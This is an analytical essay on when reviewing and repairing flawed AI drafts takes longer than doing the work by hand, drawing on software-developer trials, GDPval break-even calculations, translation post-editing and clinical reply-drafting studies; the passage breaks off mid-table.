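# When flawed AI drafts cost more than writing from scratch

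## How can an AI draft be worth less than no draft?

AI systems built on large language models can write code, analyses and prose, usually within minutes. Much of what they produce is a draft that a person still has to read, decide whether to trust, and then finish, fix or throw away. On some tasks, that work takes more time than the draft saves. Most of the research on when this happens is about software development.

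*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem in his project with an AI tool, then reverted every change and wrote the code by hand. He was one of 16 experienced open-source developers in a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. Tasks in the trial took two hours on average, so he lost at least half the time an average task took.

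### The free-disposal argument

The developer didn't have to use what the AI tool produced. If ignoring a bad draft took him no time or effort, having the draft couldn't leave him worse off, because it only gave him one more option. Economists use the term "free disposal" for the assumption that people can discard what they don't want without losing anything. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand and D minutes with the draft. A person who always picks the quicker route needs min(H, D) minutes, which is never more than H.

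Becker and colleagues make the same argument about their own trial, in which tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers could use as much or as little AI as they found helpful, so one might expect the effect on their working time to be zero at worst, since a developer who saw the tool slowing him down would stop using it. Because the tasks took longer, at least one premise of the argument must be false in practice.

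A draft is any AI output offered as a starting point for work that a person must finish or approve, such as a code patch, an analysis or a text. From-scratch time, the H above, is how long the same person would need to do the task without the draft. Review time, R, is how long it takes to read and test a draft well enough to decide whether to accept, repair or reject it. Repair time is how long it takes to bring the draft up to the required standard once the person knows what is wrong with it. A missed error is a fault that passes review, whether or not someone finds it later.

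### Where the argument fails

The most basic problem is that a person pays for a draft before knowing whether it is any good. He has to write the prompt, wait for the output and review it, and only then can he choose between repairing it and starting over. His total is therefore not min(H, D) but

prompting and waiting + R + min(H, repair time).

Even a draft that is discarded takes time to request and review. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 120 minutes from scratch, prompting and waiting take 10 minutes, and review takes 20. If the draft is useless, the task takes 150 minutes. If a second prompt also fails, it takes 180. The person may still have chosen sensibly at every step, because the time already spent could not be recovered.

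In METR's trial, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, and accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs. Becker and colleagues report that developers often reviewed, tested or modified the code before rejecting it, then sometimes gave up and sometimes tried again with a different prompt. The time lost to a rejection presumably varies a great deal, and can range from a glance at an obviously broken draft to most of an afternoon on one that looks nearly right.

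A person has to read a draft before knowing whether it is useful, so a single draft can lose time. But someone who knew the odds would ask for one only when the time they expected to save was more than the time needed to read it. Someone who keeps asking for drafts that lose time on average must therefore either misjudge the odds or want something other than speed.

There is some evidence that developers use AI even when it slows them down, both because they misjudge its effect on their speed and because it makes the work easier. Developers in the trial expected AI to shorten their tasks and still believed afterward that it had. Becker and colleagues suggest that this optimism led them to overuse the tools. But some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. The paper lists this trade of speed for ease among the factors whose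 contribution to the slowdown is unclear. Developers who accept slower work because it is easier aren't necessarily making a mistake.

Missed errors are another reason a draft can be worth less than no draft. People can choose the quicker route only if they can tell which one it is, and a draft with a hidden error looks quicker to use than it is. METR's instructions to the developers included sample notes to show what kind of remark would be useful. In one, Cursor changed a configuration file, the developer didn't notice, and it then took 30 minutes to fix the software packages that the project relied on. The sample may be invented, but it shows how a developer can accept a draft that seems finished and have to spend more time on it later.

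A study that stops measuring too early will miss some of the time people spend fixing a flawed draft. Developers in METR's trial submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Another developer, often one of the project's maintainers, reads and tests each change and may ask for corrections before merging it. The developers reported the time they spent until the change was ready to merge. Becker and colleagues say that merged changes in these projects rarely contain mistakes, because the review standards are very high. If that is right, the reported times include the work caused by most faults in the AI drafts. In a project with lax review, the same faults would be merged and somebody would have to deal with them later, and a study of this design would not count that time.

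The free-disposal argument also assumes that H is fixed, but reading a draft can change H by changing how the person thinks about the problem. One developer in the trial said he "didn't really think about some of the problems" when he used AI. If he later had to abandon a draft, he might start the real work with less understanding than he would have built up by hand. A wrong first answer can also pull the reader's later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

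The change can also be for the better. Another developer learned from Cursor about a test helper function that he hadn't known existed in his own codebase, and he keeps that knowledge even if he discards the rest of the output. A third said that AI would not have altered his approach, since it was more suggestible than he was. These remarks, from interviews and working notes, show that the effect is possible in either direction but don't measure its size.

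People outside software have made similar remarks. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners writing audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Participants said that when they had a draft, they concentrated on checking and refining it instead of deciding what to describe. Eight said that drafts helped them notice visual details they might otherwise have missed. But four said that poor drafts could make more work than writing the description from scratch, and one complained that corrections took up time that should have gone into describing. The study reports these as impressions rather than timings, and people often misjudge how long a task took them, as METR's developers did. Still, the remarks suggest that the problem isn't limited to code.

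Finally, the person who decides to use a draft may not be the person who loses time on it. A developer can be right that a draft saves him an hour, while a reviewer loses two. The project is then an hour worse off than with no draft, and the developer's good judgement won't correct this because he never sees the reviewer's lost time.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, offer the broadest evidence that costs move in this direction. They followed 718 firms, comparing early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously, developers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of finished work items rose slightly, but chance could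 explain the increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* adds, from the same paper, that the average time to review and merge a pull request went from 7.03 to 10.48 days and the proportion of employees doing reviews rose by 14%.

Those days include more waiting than work, and a flood of new pull requests would lengthen the queue even if every one were perfect. The larger share of changes that needed revision is better evidence that the drafts themselves created work for reviewers.

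METR's trial captured little of this burden because it counted only the developer's own active time. Neither a three-day wait for a review nor the reviewer's hours added to the total. I doubt the omission matters much in that setting, because developers there knew how strict the reviews would be, and Becker and colleagues found no visible drop in the quality of submitted pull requests when AI was allowed. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance.

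### One bad draft and a losing practice

A draft can waste time even when asking for drafts like it saves time overall, and people often confuse the two claims. The developer who wasted an hour is evidence only that one draft wasted time. Another developer in the same trial was working for the first time with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project's history, and he estimated that the job would have taken him three more hours without AI. By that estimate, AI saved a net two hours across the two tasks, even though one of the drafts was worthless.

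It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and think the drafts save time when overall they lose it. Suppose nine drafts out of ten save ten minutes each and the tenth adds two hours of work. The person remembers a tool that nearly always helps, but over the ten tasks he has lost half an hour.

Memory is also a poor guide because nobody observes how long a task finished with a draft would have taken without one. A randomized trial solves this problem by using chance to decide which tasks are done with AI, as METR did with a simulated coin flip for each task. The two groups of tasks should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in working time too large to be luck must come from the AI.

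The answer also depends on when it is measured. METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI tools sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by giving every participant an AI model and randomizing which one. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large gain, but because no group worked without AI, the study can't show whether either model's drafts are better than no draft.

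### What a pass/fail score leaves out

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks that each AI attempt either passes or fails, doesn't show whether a flawed draft is worth less than no draft. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar test at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The result suggests that AI still produces flawed drafts, but it doesn't show that Epoch's staff would have been quicker without them.

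A failed attempt can contain most of the work. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that AI agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could often write the core of a solution correctly for projects in the trial, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. If the standard is a change that maintainers would merge, each of those attempts scores zero, even though a developer might need only a short while to finish it. An attempt based on a wrong idea of how the program stores its data would also score zero, but fixing it might take longer than writing the code from scratch.

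Passing attempts also differ in how long they take to check. A person can confirm a one-line fix at a glance, but a correct change spread over thirty files may take longer to check than it would have taken to write by hand. Both get the same score, because the score only measures whether the draft met the standard. It leaves out review and repair time, which determine whether the draft was worth having.

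## How good must a draft be before it saves time?

Whether drafts of a given quality save time depends on how long people take to review them and how long the same work takes by hand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates both for an OpenAI benchmark of office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and many involve spreadsheets, slide decks or design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a human expert's completed work. To score a model, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work.

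The success rate, w, is the probability that a draft is good enough to use without redoing the task. Patwardhan and colleagues set it equal to the model's win rate, which is how often the grader preferred the model's work to the human's.

### One attempt

The simplest policy in the paper is to ask for one draft and do the task by hand if the draft falls short. The person waits M minutes for the model to run and spends R minutes on review, whatever the draft turns out to be like. With probability 1 − w the draft fails, and he then needs the full H minutes to do the task himself. The expected time is

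M + R + (1 − w)H.

This leaves out the time it takes to write the prompt, and it assumes that a failed draft has no parts worth keeping.

Working alone takes H. Asking for a draft is quicker when M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which is the same as saying that wH is more than M + R. Here wH is the work that drafts save on average, and M + R is the time that every draft costs, good or bad. Dividing by H gives the break-even success rate, at which asking for a draft takes as long on average as working alone:

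break-even w = (M + R)/H.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the times for 220 of the tasks. Experts reported how long each task takes in practice, and other experts checked those reports. The average, H, was 404 minutes. R was 109 minutes, the average time graders spent on a task the first time they judged it. The models ran for between one and five minutes, so M hardly matters. The break-even success rate is about 27% for the fastest model and 28% for the slowest. Reviewing a draft takes a little over a quarter of the time needed to do the task from scratch, so a little over a quarter of the drafts have to succeed to make up for the time spent reviewing them all.

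The table gives results for four OpenAI models that the company tested in 2025. A speed of 1x means as fast as working alone. The win rates and speeds come from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the minutes follow from their averages.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time, one attempt | Speed, one attempt | Speed, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 min | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 min | 1.02x | 1.06x |
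| o3 | 35.2% | 373 min | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 min | 1.12x | 1.39x |

An expert who followed this policy would lose about an hour per task with GPT-4o, roughly break even with o4-mini, and save 44 minutes with GPT-5. The break-even rate is slightly lower in money terms, at about 24%, because an average review cost $86 in wages and an average task cost $361.

Nobody in the study worked this way. The speeds are calculated from separately measured parts, so they are weaker evidence than a trial in which people do tasks with and without AI. But they show how much review matters. Dividing H by M, which ignores review, makes GPT-5 look 90 times as fast as an expert. With review included, even a model that was as fast as GPT-5 and never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast.

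### Trying again after a failure

A person whose draft fails can also ask for another one. If he keeps asking until one is good enough, and each attempt has the same chance w of success, he needs 1/w attempts on average. The expected time is (M + R)/w, which equals H when w is (M + R)/H, so the break-even success rate is the same as for a single attempt.

The reason is that, under these assumptions, a failed attempt leaves the person exactly where he began. He has the same task to do and the same odds on the next draft. If the first attempt was worth making, so is the next, and if it wasn't, neither is any later one. The average time saved by someone who allows himself up to n attempts before doing the task by hand works out as

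[1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] × [H − (M + R)/w].

The first bracket is the probability that at least one of the n drafts succeeds. It is always positive, so more attempts can make a gain or a loss bigger but can't turn one into the other. With GPT-5, the saving grows from 44 minutes for one attempt to 113 minutes for unlimited attempts. With GPT-4o, the loss grows from one hour to eight, so the expert would spend nearly 15 hours on a task that takes less than seven by hand.

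Real attempts aren't independent, and this affects the retry figures in both directions. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the table understates the benefit of retrying, because a professional will adjust his prompt to fix what went wrong and will review later drafts faster as he gets used to the task.

On the other hand, a failure is evidence that the model can't do the task. In an extreme case, GPT-5 might always succeed on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. The figure for one attempt would still be 1.12x, but someone who kept retrying a task the model can't do would never finish. In a milder case, suppose it succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and 18% of the time on the other half, and nobody knows in advance which are which. The average is still 39%. After one failure, the chance that the next draft succeeds is 32%, which is above the break-even rate of 28%. After two failures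 it is 26%, so the person should do the task himself. The 1.39x in the table assumes that the chance of success stays the same after each failure, so it is too optimistic for a person who retries with the same prompt.

### When part of a failed draft is useful

In practice, a failed draft can change how much work is left. The rework factor, κ, is the cost of finishing after a failed draft as a share of from-scratch time. It is below 1 if the person can reuse parts and above 1 if the draft gets in the way. The term comes from a mathematical model of AI use at work by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Putting κ into the GDPval formula gives an expected time of

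M + R + (1 − w)κH,

and a break-even success rate of

1 − [1 − (M + R)/H]/κ.

With GPT-5's running time and κ = 1, the break-even success rate is 28%, as before. It drops to about 10% at κ = 0.8, where the person can reuse a fifth of the work, and rises to 35% at κ = 1.1. If κ is below about 0.72, asking for a draft saves time even if no draft is ever good enough to use as it stands, because reusing parts of the failed drafts saves more time than reviewing them takes.

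The conclusions about the 2025 models are therefore fairly fragile. GPT-4o would break even if a failed draft reduced the remaining work by 17%, and GPT-5's gain would disappear if a failed draft increased it by 18%. GDPval doesn't measure κ, so it can't rule out either possibility.

Huang and colleagues only consider values of κ between 0 and 1, so the figure for 1.1 extends their idea. They also find that lowering κ from 1 to 0.8 changes very little in their model. In their example the AI fails on 35% of tasks, so cutting the rework by a fifth saves the worker at most 7% of the time the task takes by hand. A small change in time can still move break-even a long way, here from 28% to 10%, because one extra percentage point of success saves only about four minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

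### When to discard a draft

Someone who has reviewed a draft can't get that time back, so they should compare only the expected repair time with the time needed to start again, and choose the shorter.

Suppose the expert has spent 109 minutes reviewing a draft, thinks he can repair it in 350 minutes, and would need 404 to start again. He should repair it, because that would take 54 minutes less than starting again, although he will still spend about an hour more in total than if he had never asked for the draft. If repair would take 450 minutes, he should discard the draft, even though the review will then have gained him nothing. People often fail to choose the option with the least work remaining, partly because a wrong draft can affect how they see the task.

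The rule also limits the rework factor, κ. A writer who estimates repair times accurately and always picks the faster route never needs more time than a fresh start would take. So if κ is above 1, either the writer kept repairing a draft they should have dropped, or reading it made their fresh start take longer than H.

Repair times are often hard to estimate, and it can make sense to begin a repair even when its expected time is longer than starting again would take. Say a developer thinks a bug in a draft is equally likely to take one hour or 14 hours to fix, an average of seven and a half, while starting again would take seven. If half an hour of work on the bug would show him which case he is in, he can finish the repair in the easy case and start again in the hard one. This takes one hour in the easy case and seven and a half in the hard one, for an average of four and a quarter. Beginning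 the repair therefore makes sense, provided he does stop after half an hour if the bug turns out to be hard to fix.

A reviewer can also reject a draft before he finishes reading it. If the first page shows that it answers the wrong question, he doesn't need to read the other twenty. GDPval's formula counts the full review time, R, for every draft, so it overstates the time lost to obviously bad ones. If an expert could reject every failed draft in 20 minutes and spent 109 minutes only on those he accepted, the break-even success rate with GPT-5's running time would fall from 28% to about 8%. At the same success rate, a model whose failures are obvious therefore wastes much less time than one whose failures look like good work.

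### Why a worker may rationally rely on AI too much

Huang and colleagues drop two assumptions made so far: that the person who asks for the draft bears all the costs, and that review always reveals whether the draft is good enough. In their model, a worker decides whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. His employer cares more than he does about whether the task succeeds, relative to the effort it takes.

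Written with the symbols used here, the worker's expected cost when he uses AI is

M + R + (1 − w)φκH,

where φ is the probability that he notices an error when there is one. GDPval's formula is the special case in which φ and κ are both 1. If the worker checks less carefully, R falls, and so does φ. He then finds fewer errors and has fewer to fix, so his total falls twice over. A worker who checks nothing is done as soon as the model is.

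The worker also loses something when the task fails, but whether that is enough to stop him from using AI without checking depends on the stakes. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort costs. Suppose the worker is bad at spotting AI errors, and doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort. If he uses AI and doesn't check, he saves the 3 units and loses 1.4 from the lower success rate, for a net gain of 1.6. The employer saves 0.9 but loses 2.6, for a net loss of 1.7.

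Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. The worker makes the choice that is best for him, without misjudging the AI or acting on a bias, and the quality of his work falls. They prove that the effect depends mainly on how well a worker can verify AI output. AI makes good verifiers more valuable to the employer and can make bad ones less valuable than they were before.

In the model, improving the AI or a worker's checking can also lower quality. Workers who are poor at checking may hand a better AI tasks they used to do well by hand. A worker who gets slightly better at checking may switch to AI before his checking is good enough to protect the employer. These switches tend to be sudden, because in the basic model a worker is always better off using AI either for every task of a given kind or for none. If workers also overestimate the AI, quality falls in a wider range of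 cases.

All of this is theory, and the paper presents it that way. It uses real data only once, as an illustration, from a single clinician reading 38 X-ray cases. The reported success rates imply that the clinician got every finding right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's predictions, while the AI alone did so in 14. The two-case difference between working with and without AI could easily be chance. The recorded times were longer with AI, and the paper reports a saving only after subtracting an estimate of the time spent on the interface. The argument for over-delegation therefore rests on the model's logic, which is convincing where somebody other than the worker bears the consequences of errors. It is less convincing for developers who maintain their own projects, because they have to deal with any errors they merge.

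### Problems with the 28% figure

The standard for success probably matters most. The time formula counts a draft as a failure even if it ties with the expert's work or is usable but slightly worse. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate the GPT-5 drafts that lost to the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and nearly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the other 23%, the experts judged the model's version to be better.

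If only the bad and catastrophic drafts need redoing, at most 18% of GPT-5's drafts fail (29% of 61%). The expected time drops from 360 minutes to about 185, and the speedup rises from 1.12x to about 2.2x, a bigger change than from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Some of that gain comes from accepting subpar drafts that are worse than the expert's version. An employer who needs expert quality would have to add the time spent improving those drafts, which the study didn't measure.

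It isn't clear whether 109 minutes is too high or too low an estimate of review time. Graders had to learn an unfamiliar task and read at least two pieces of work, so someone reviewing a single draft for his own task should be faster. But graders only had to decide which version was better, often with an expert's finished work in front of them. Someone who will be responsible for the result has to check the figures himself, with no finished version to compare them with. With GPT-5's running time, break-even is 13% if his review takes 50 minutes and 51% if it takes 200. At 200 minutes, GPT-5's drafts would lose time.

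Review is also less reliable than the formula assumes. Human graders agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. An unreliable reviewer will reject some good drafts and accept some bad ones, and both mistakes make drafts less valuable than the formula implies.

Human work also needs checking, by the person who did it or a supervisor, and is sometimes inadequate. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula accounts for neither, which makes working alone look faster than it is. If every piece of human work also needed 109 minutes of review, the break-even rate would be 22%.

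Writing prompts, by contrast, reduces the time saved. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context written down, but at work that context is often in a person's head. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. A person can avoid this by writing a full prompt, but that takes time he wouldn't need if he did the task himself. Spending 30 minutes on the prompt would reduce GPT-5's saving from 44 minutes to 14.

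Models won most often on tasks that take under two hours, and less often the longer the task. The table probably overstates how much time they save, because its speeds use the average win rate and the average task length. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins on 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins on 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the saving is only 11 minutes per task, because most of the wins are on tasks where there is little time to save. A person can partly avoid the problem by using AI only on the kinds of task where it saves time.

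The average task length is uncertain because it relies on experts' reports of their own working times. The paper's summary statistics for the same 220 tasks also give a mean of 9.5 hours, while the calculation uses 6.7. With a mean of 9.5 hours, break-even would be 20%, and using GPT-4o would still lose time, but less.

The formula treats a catastrophic draft as an ordinary failure that the reviewer catches and redoes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or under 2% of all its drafts, were catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 saves only 44 minutes per task on the paper's strict standard, so if these drafts got past review and each took more than about 40 hours to put right, they would wipe out the whole gain. Leaving out this risk makes drafts look better than they are, especially in fields like medicine, where one missed error can do great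 harm.

### Newer models

The models in the table are well behind current ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied against human experts 84.9% of the time on GDPval, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on the same measure.

These rates include ties, so they aren't comparable with the win rates in the table. But a draft as good as an expert's is surely good enough to use, so in that sense these rates are a better estimate of w. If review still takes 109 minutes and the model runs for five, GPT-5.5 would make an expert about 2.3 times as fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1.6 times. Both are far above break-even. With GPT-5.5, the expert would need about 175 minutes per task, including the 109 minutes of review. Better drafts can't reduce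 review time unless they are also easier to check.

Later results don't include a success rate against people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's adaptation of the benchmark, which ranks models against each other using the Elo system from chess. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leave GDPval out. By November 2026, OpenAI was using an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on that test, but gives no overall score.

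A high success rate on GDPval also doesn't carry over to harder work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on tasks from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and the best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month.

If 12% of drafts succeeded on GDPval's tasks, asking for a draft would lose about an hour per task on average. The same success rate might not lose time on harder tasks, because the result depends on how long a draft takes to check compared with how long the work takes to do. If a chip design problem takes an engineer 40 hours by hand and a proposed solution takes three hours to test, drafts save time once more than about 8% of them succeed. If testing takes ten hours, the success rate must exceed 25%, and at 12% the engineer would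 lose about five hours per problem on average.

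## What happens to editing time when the quality of the draft is varied?

The most direct way to test the break-even condition is to time people as they edit better and worse drafts of the same work and do some of it from scratch. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* did this for audio description. Each of the 30 beginners described five YouTube videos of about two minutes each, one from scratch, two by editing weak AI drafts and two by editing better ones.

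The researchers made the weak drafts by telling an AI model only to "describe the scene". For the better ones, they gave GPT-4o professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes, then had it shorten the text to fit the pauses in the dialogue. For a video about neurons, the weak draft had 63 clips of narration and the better draft had 12. A professional describer who reviewed samples thought editors could correct the better drafts but would probably have to delete the whole weak neuroscience draft and start again.

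The participants' average times were as follows.

| Videos | No draft | Weak draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38.4 min | 30.0 min | 14.0 min |
| Hard | not tested | 31.9 min | 13.9 min |

On the easy videos, the better drafts cut the time by 64% compared with writing from scratch. The weak drafts cut it by 22%, but that saving is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, which only looks for a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Participants also rated how demanding each task was on a 100-point scale, averaging 42 without a draft, 37 with a weak one and 29 with a better one. Only the difference between having no draft and having a better one was statistically significant.

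On easy videos, a weak draft saved less time than a good one, but editing it took no longer than writing from scratch. The hard videos could be different. Participants wrote from scratch only for two cooking videos, because doing so for hard ones would have made the sessions too long. We therefore don't know how long the neuroscience video takes to describe without a draft, although its weak draft was the most likely to lose time. The participants who complained that poor drafts made extra work were most frustrated by the neuroscience and origami videos. But participants also said that the neuroscience video would have been hard to describe from a blank page, so even a bad draft may have helped.

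### Deletions and missed errors

According to the editing logs, people spent the extra time deleting clips and revising text. They deleted an average of 11.3 clips from each weak draft and 1.1 from each better one. They made 5.6 text edits per weak draft and 2.4 per better one, and a larger share of the edits to weak drafts were major rewrites (46% against 34%).

Most of the deletions were easy, which may explain why such poor drafts still saved time. In 83% of cases, the deleted clip repeated what a neighbouring clip already described, so an editor could remove it with little thought. The neuroscience video accounted for 423 of the 664 clips that people deleted from weak drafts.

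Editors were much worse at finding small factual errors in the better drafts. The origami video showed the paper being turned 90 degrees, but the draft instructions gave 45, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The neuroscience draft put a circle around the wrong part of the neuron. Two of 15 editors changed that sentence, and one of them only deleted a word.

Drafts also affected what people left out. One cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which neither draft mentioned. Of the 16 people who wrote from scratch, 14 included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the better draft and one of the six who edited the weak one. These are small groups and a single instruction, but the pattern suggests that people busy with repairs paid less attention to the video. The researchers didn't evaluate the finished descriptions, so some of the eight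 minutes that weak drafts appeared to save may have come from less complete work.

### Machine translation before language models

Translators have worked with flawed machine drafts for much longer. They call correcting them post-editing, and researchers usually measure the time it takes in seconds per word. Researchers often score the machine's raw output with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely its wording matches a human translation of the same text.

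In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) trained nine English–Spanish systems of decreasing quality, all of the statistical kind then in use, by halving the training data each time. The worst system learned from less than 1% of the text used for the best. Nine professional translators each corrected a different mix of output from the nine systems. They needed 4.06 seconds per word with the best system and 5.03 with the worst, or about 44 minutes against 54 for a 650-word news article. Each additional BLEU point saved about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4%.

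The worst drafts also led to worse translations. After editing, 24% of sentences from the worst system fell below the researchers' own pass mark, compared with 11% from the best, although the difference between those two systems could be due to chance. If the translators had brought every text up to the same standard, the time difference would presumably have been larger. Nobody in the experiment translated from scratch, so it shows how much time worse drafts add but not whether editing any of them took longer than translating without a draft.

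*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) included the missing comparison. By then the industry had moved to neural networks, which produce more fluent translations. Fifteen professionals translated news, legal, audit and technical texts from English into Czech. They started some passages from the output of one of 13 neural systems, some from a human translation and some from scratch. Other professionals then reviewed the results. The table shows the times for a selection of starting points. Labels beginning with M are versions of one research system, and the totals are simple sums.

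| Starting text | BLEU | Translator, s/word | Reviewer, s/word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 3.17 | 2.32 | 5.49 |
| M08 | 36.4 | 4.10 | 2.12 | 6.22 |
| M01 | 25.4 | 5.13 | 2.29 | 7.42 |
| Google | 37.6 | 4.52 | 3.12 | 7.64 |
| None | – | 6.00 | 3.37 | 9.37 |
| M09 | 37.4 | 5.41 | 4.41 | 9.82 |
| M11 | 37.4 | 8.01 | 2.34 | 10.35 |
| M06 | 35.7 | 8.25 | 2.53 | 10.78 |
| M10 | 37.4 | 6.45 | 4.83 | 11.28 |

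Translators took longer to edit drafts from six of the 13 systems than to translate from scratch. For four of those systems the difference was under half a second per word, but drafts from M11 and M06 took at least a third longer, which looks like a real loss. M11 had one of the highest BLEU scores, whereas M01 saved time despite having by far the lowest. Across all 13 systems, a higher score went with slightly slower editing, but among the best eight it went with faster editing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between BLEU and editing time is weak, and advise companies not to expect small improvements in a system to save much work.

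Part of the disorder probably comes from the design. Only one translator edited each system's version of each document, so each time in the table is based on eight pairings of a translator with a document. In the earlier Spanish experiment, the slowest translator took more than twice as long per word as the fastest, a much wider gap than between the best and worst systems. A few slow translators editing M06's drafts could therefore make M06 look bad. The recorded times also included breaks, and Zouhar and colleagues say that their method of filtering these out significantly affected the results. They conclude cautiously that translating from scratch wasn't significantly slower than post-editing.

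With M09, the translator finished about 0.6 seconds per word sooner than with no draft, but the reviewer then needed a second longer. The extra time with M11 may have improved the translations. After editing, those that began with its output had the least severe errors of all, averaging 0.28 on the reviewers' scale, compared with 0.61 for passages translated from scratch.

Translators believe that some drafts are too bad to use. One who answered a survey for *QE4PE* (2025), a study of post-editing machine translation (MT), wrote that "Bad MT is worse than no MT for specialized domains". Neither the Spanish nor the Czech experiment gives a score below which people should translate from scratch. A BLEU threshold would have been misleading in the Czech data, because it would have rejected M01 and kept M11.

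### Trials with language models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) is the closest test of translation with large language models. It randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to none, and had them translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. A text took 601 seconds on average without AI and 414 seconds, or 31% less, with any of the models. Graders scored the translations about the same.

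The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to its capability. With each tenfold increase in compute, translators worked about 12% faster and their grades rose by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

Merali doesn't report a time for each model, but the fitted trend suggests that even the weakest probably didn't slow translators down on average. The time falls by about 51 seconds for each tenfold increase in compute, and the models covered a little more than a hundredfold range. Even if the average of 414 seconds were the largest model's time, the smallest model's would be only about 110 seconds longer, still more than a minute below the time without AI. This assumes the trend is a straight line across the whole range. The translators could also ignore a model that wasn't helping, whereas the editors in the Czech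 experiment found the machine's text already filled in.

A later trial with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. People finished tasks about 8% faster for each year newer their model was. AI raised earnings per minute by $0.83 on analysis and writing, but by only $0.18 on tasks that involved other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The smaller gain could be due to chance. The models could only exchange text with the user, so they could do less of the work in other software than current AI agents can.

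### Reading and writing replies to patients

Doctors in some health systems now see an AI-drafted reply when they open a patient's message. Researchers haven't deliberately varied the quality of these drafts, but the software records reading and writing time separately, so researchers can measure how much reading time a draft adds before it saves any time.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* compared 10,679 replies by 122 physicians, some of whom got drafts from GPT-4. Among the 25 physicians who got drafts first, median writing time fell from 70 seconds to 60, then rose to 65. Their median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31 and stayed there, while it rose by only two seconds among physicians who never got drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that, overall, the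 study found longer reading times, no change in writing time and significantly longer replies. Physicians therefore spent slightly more time per message, and the longer replies were a benefit only if patients wanted them.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* comes closer to comparing good drafts with bad ones, because it sorts replies by how much of the draft the clinician kept. The figures are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.

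| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a blank reply | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
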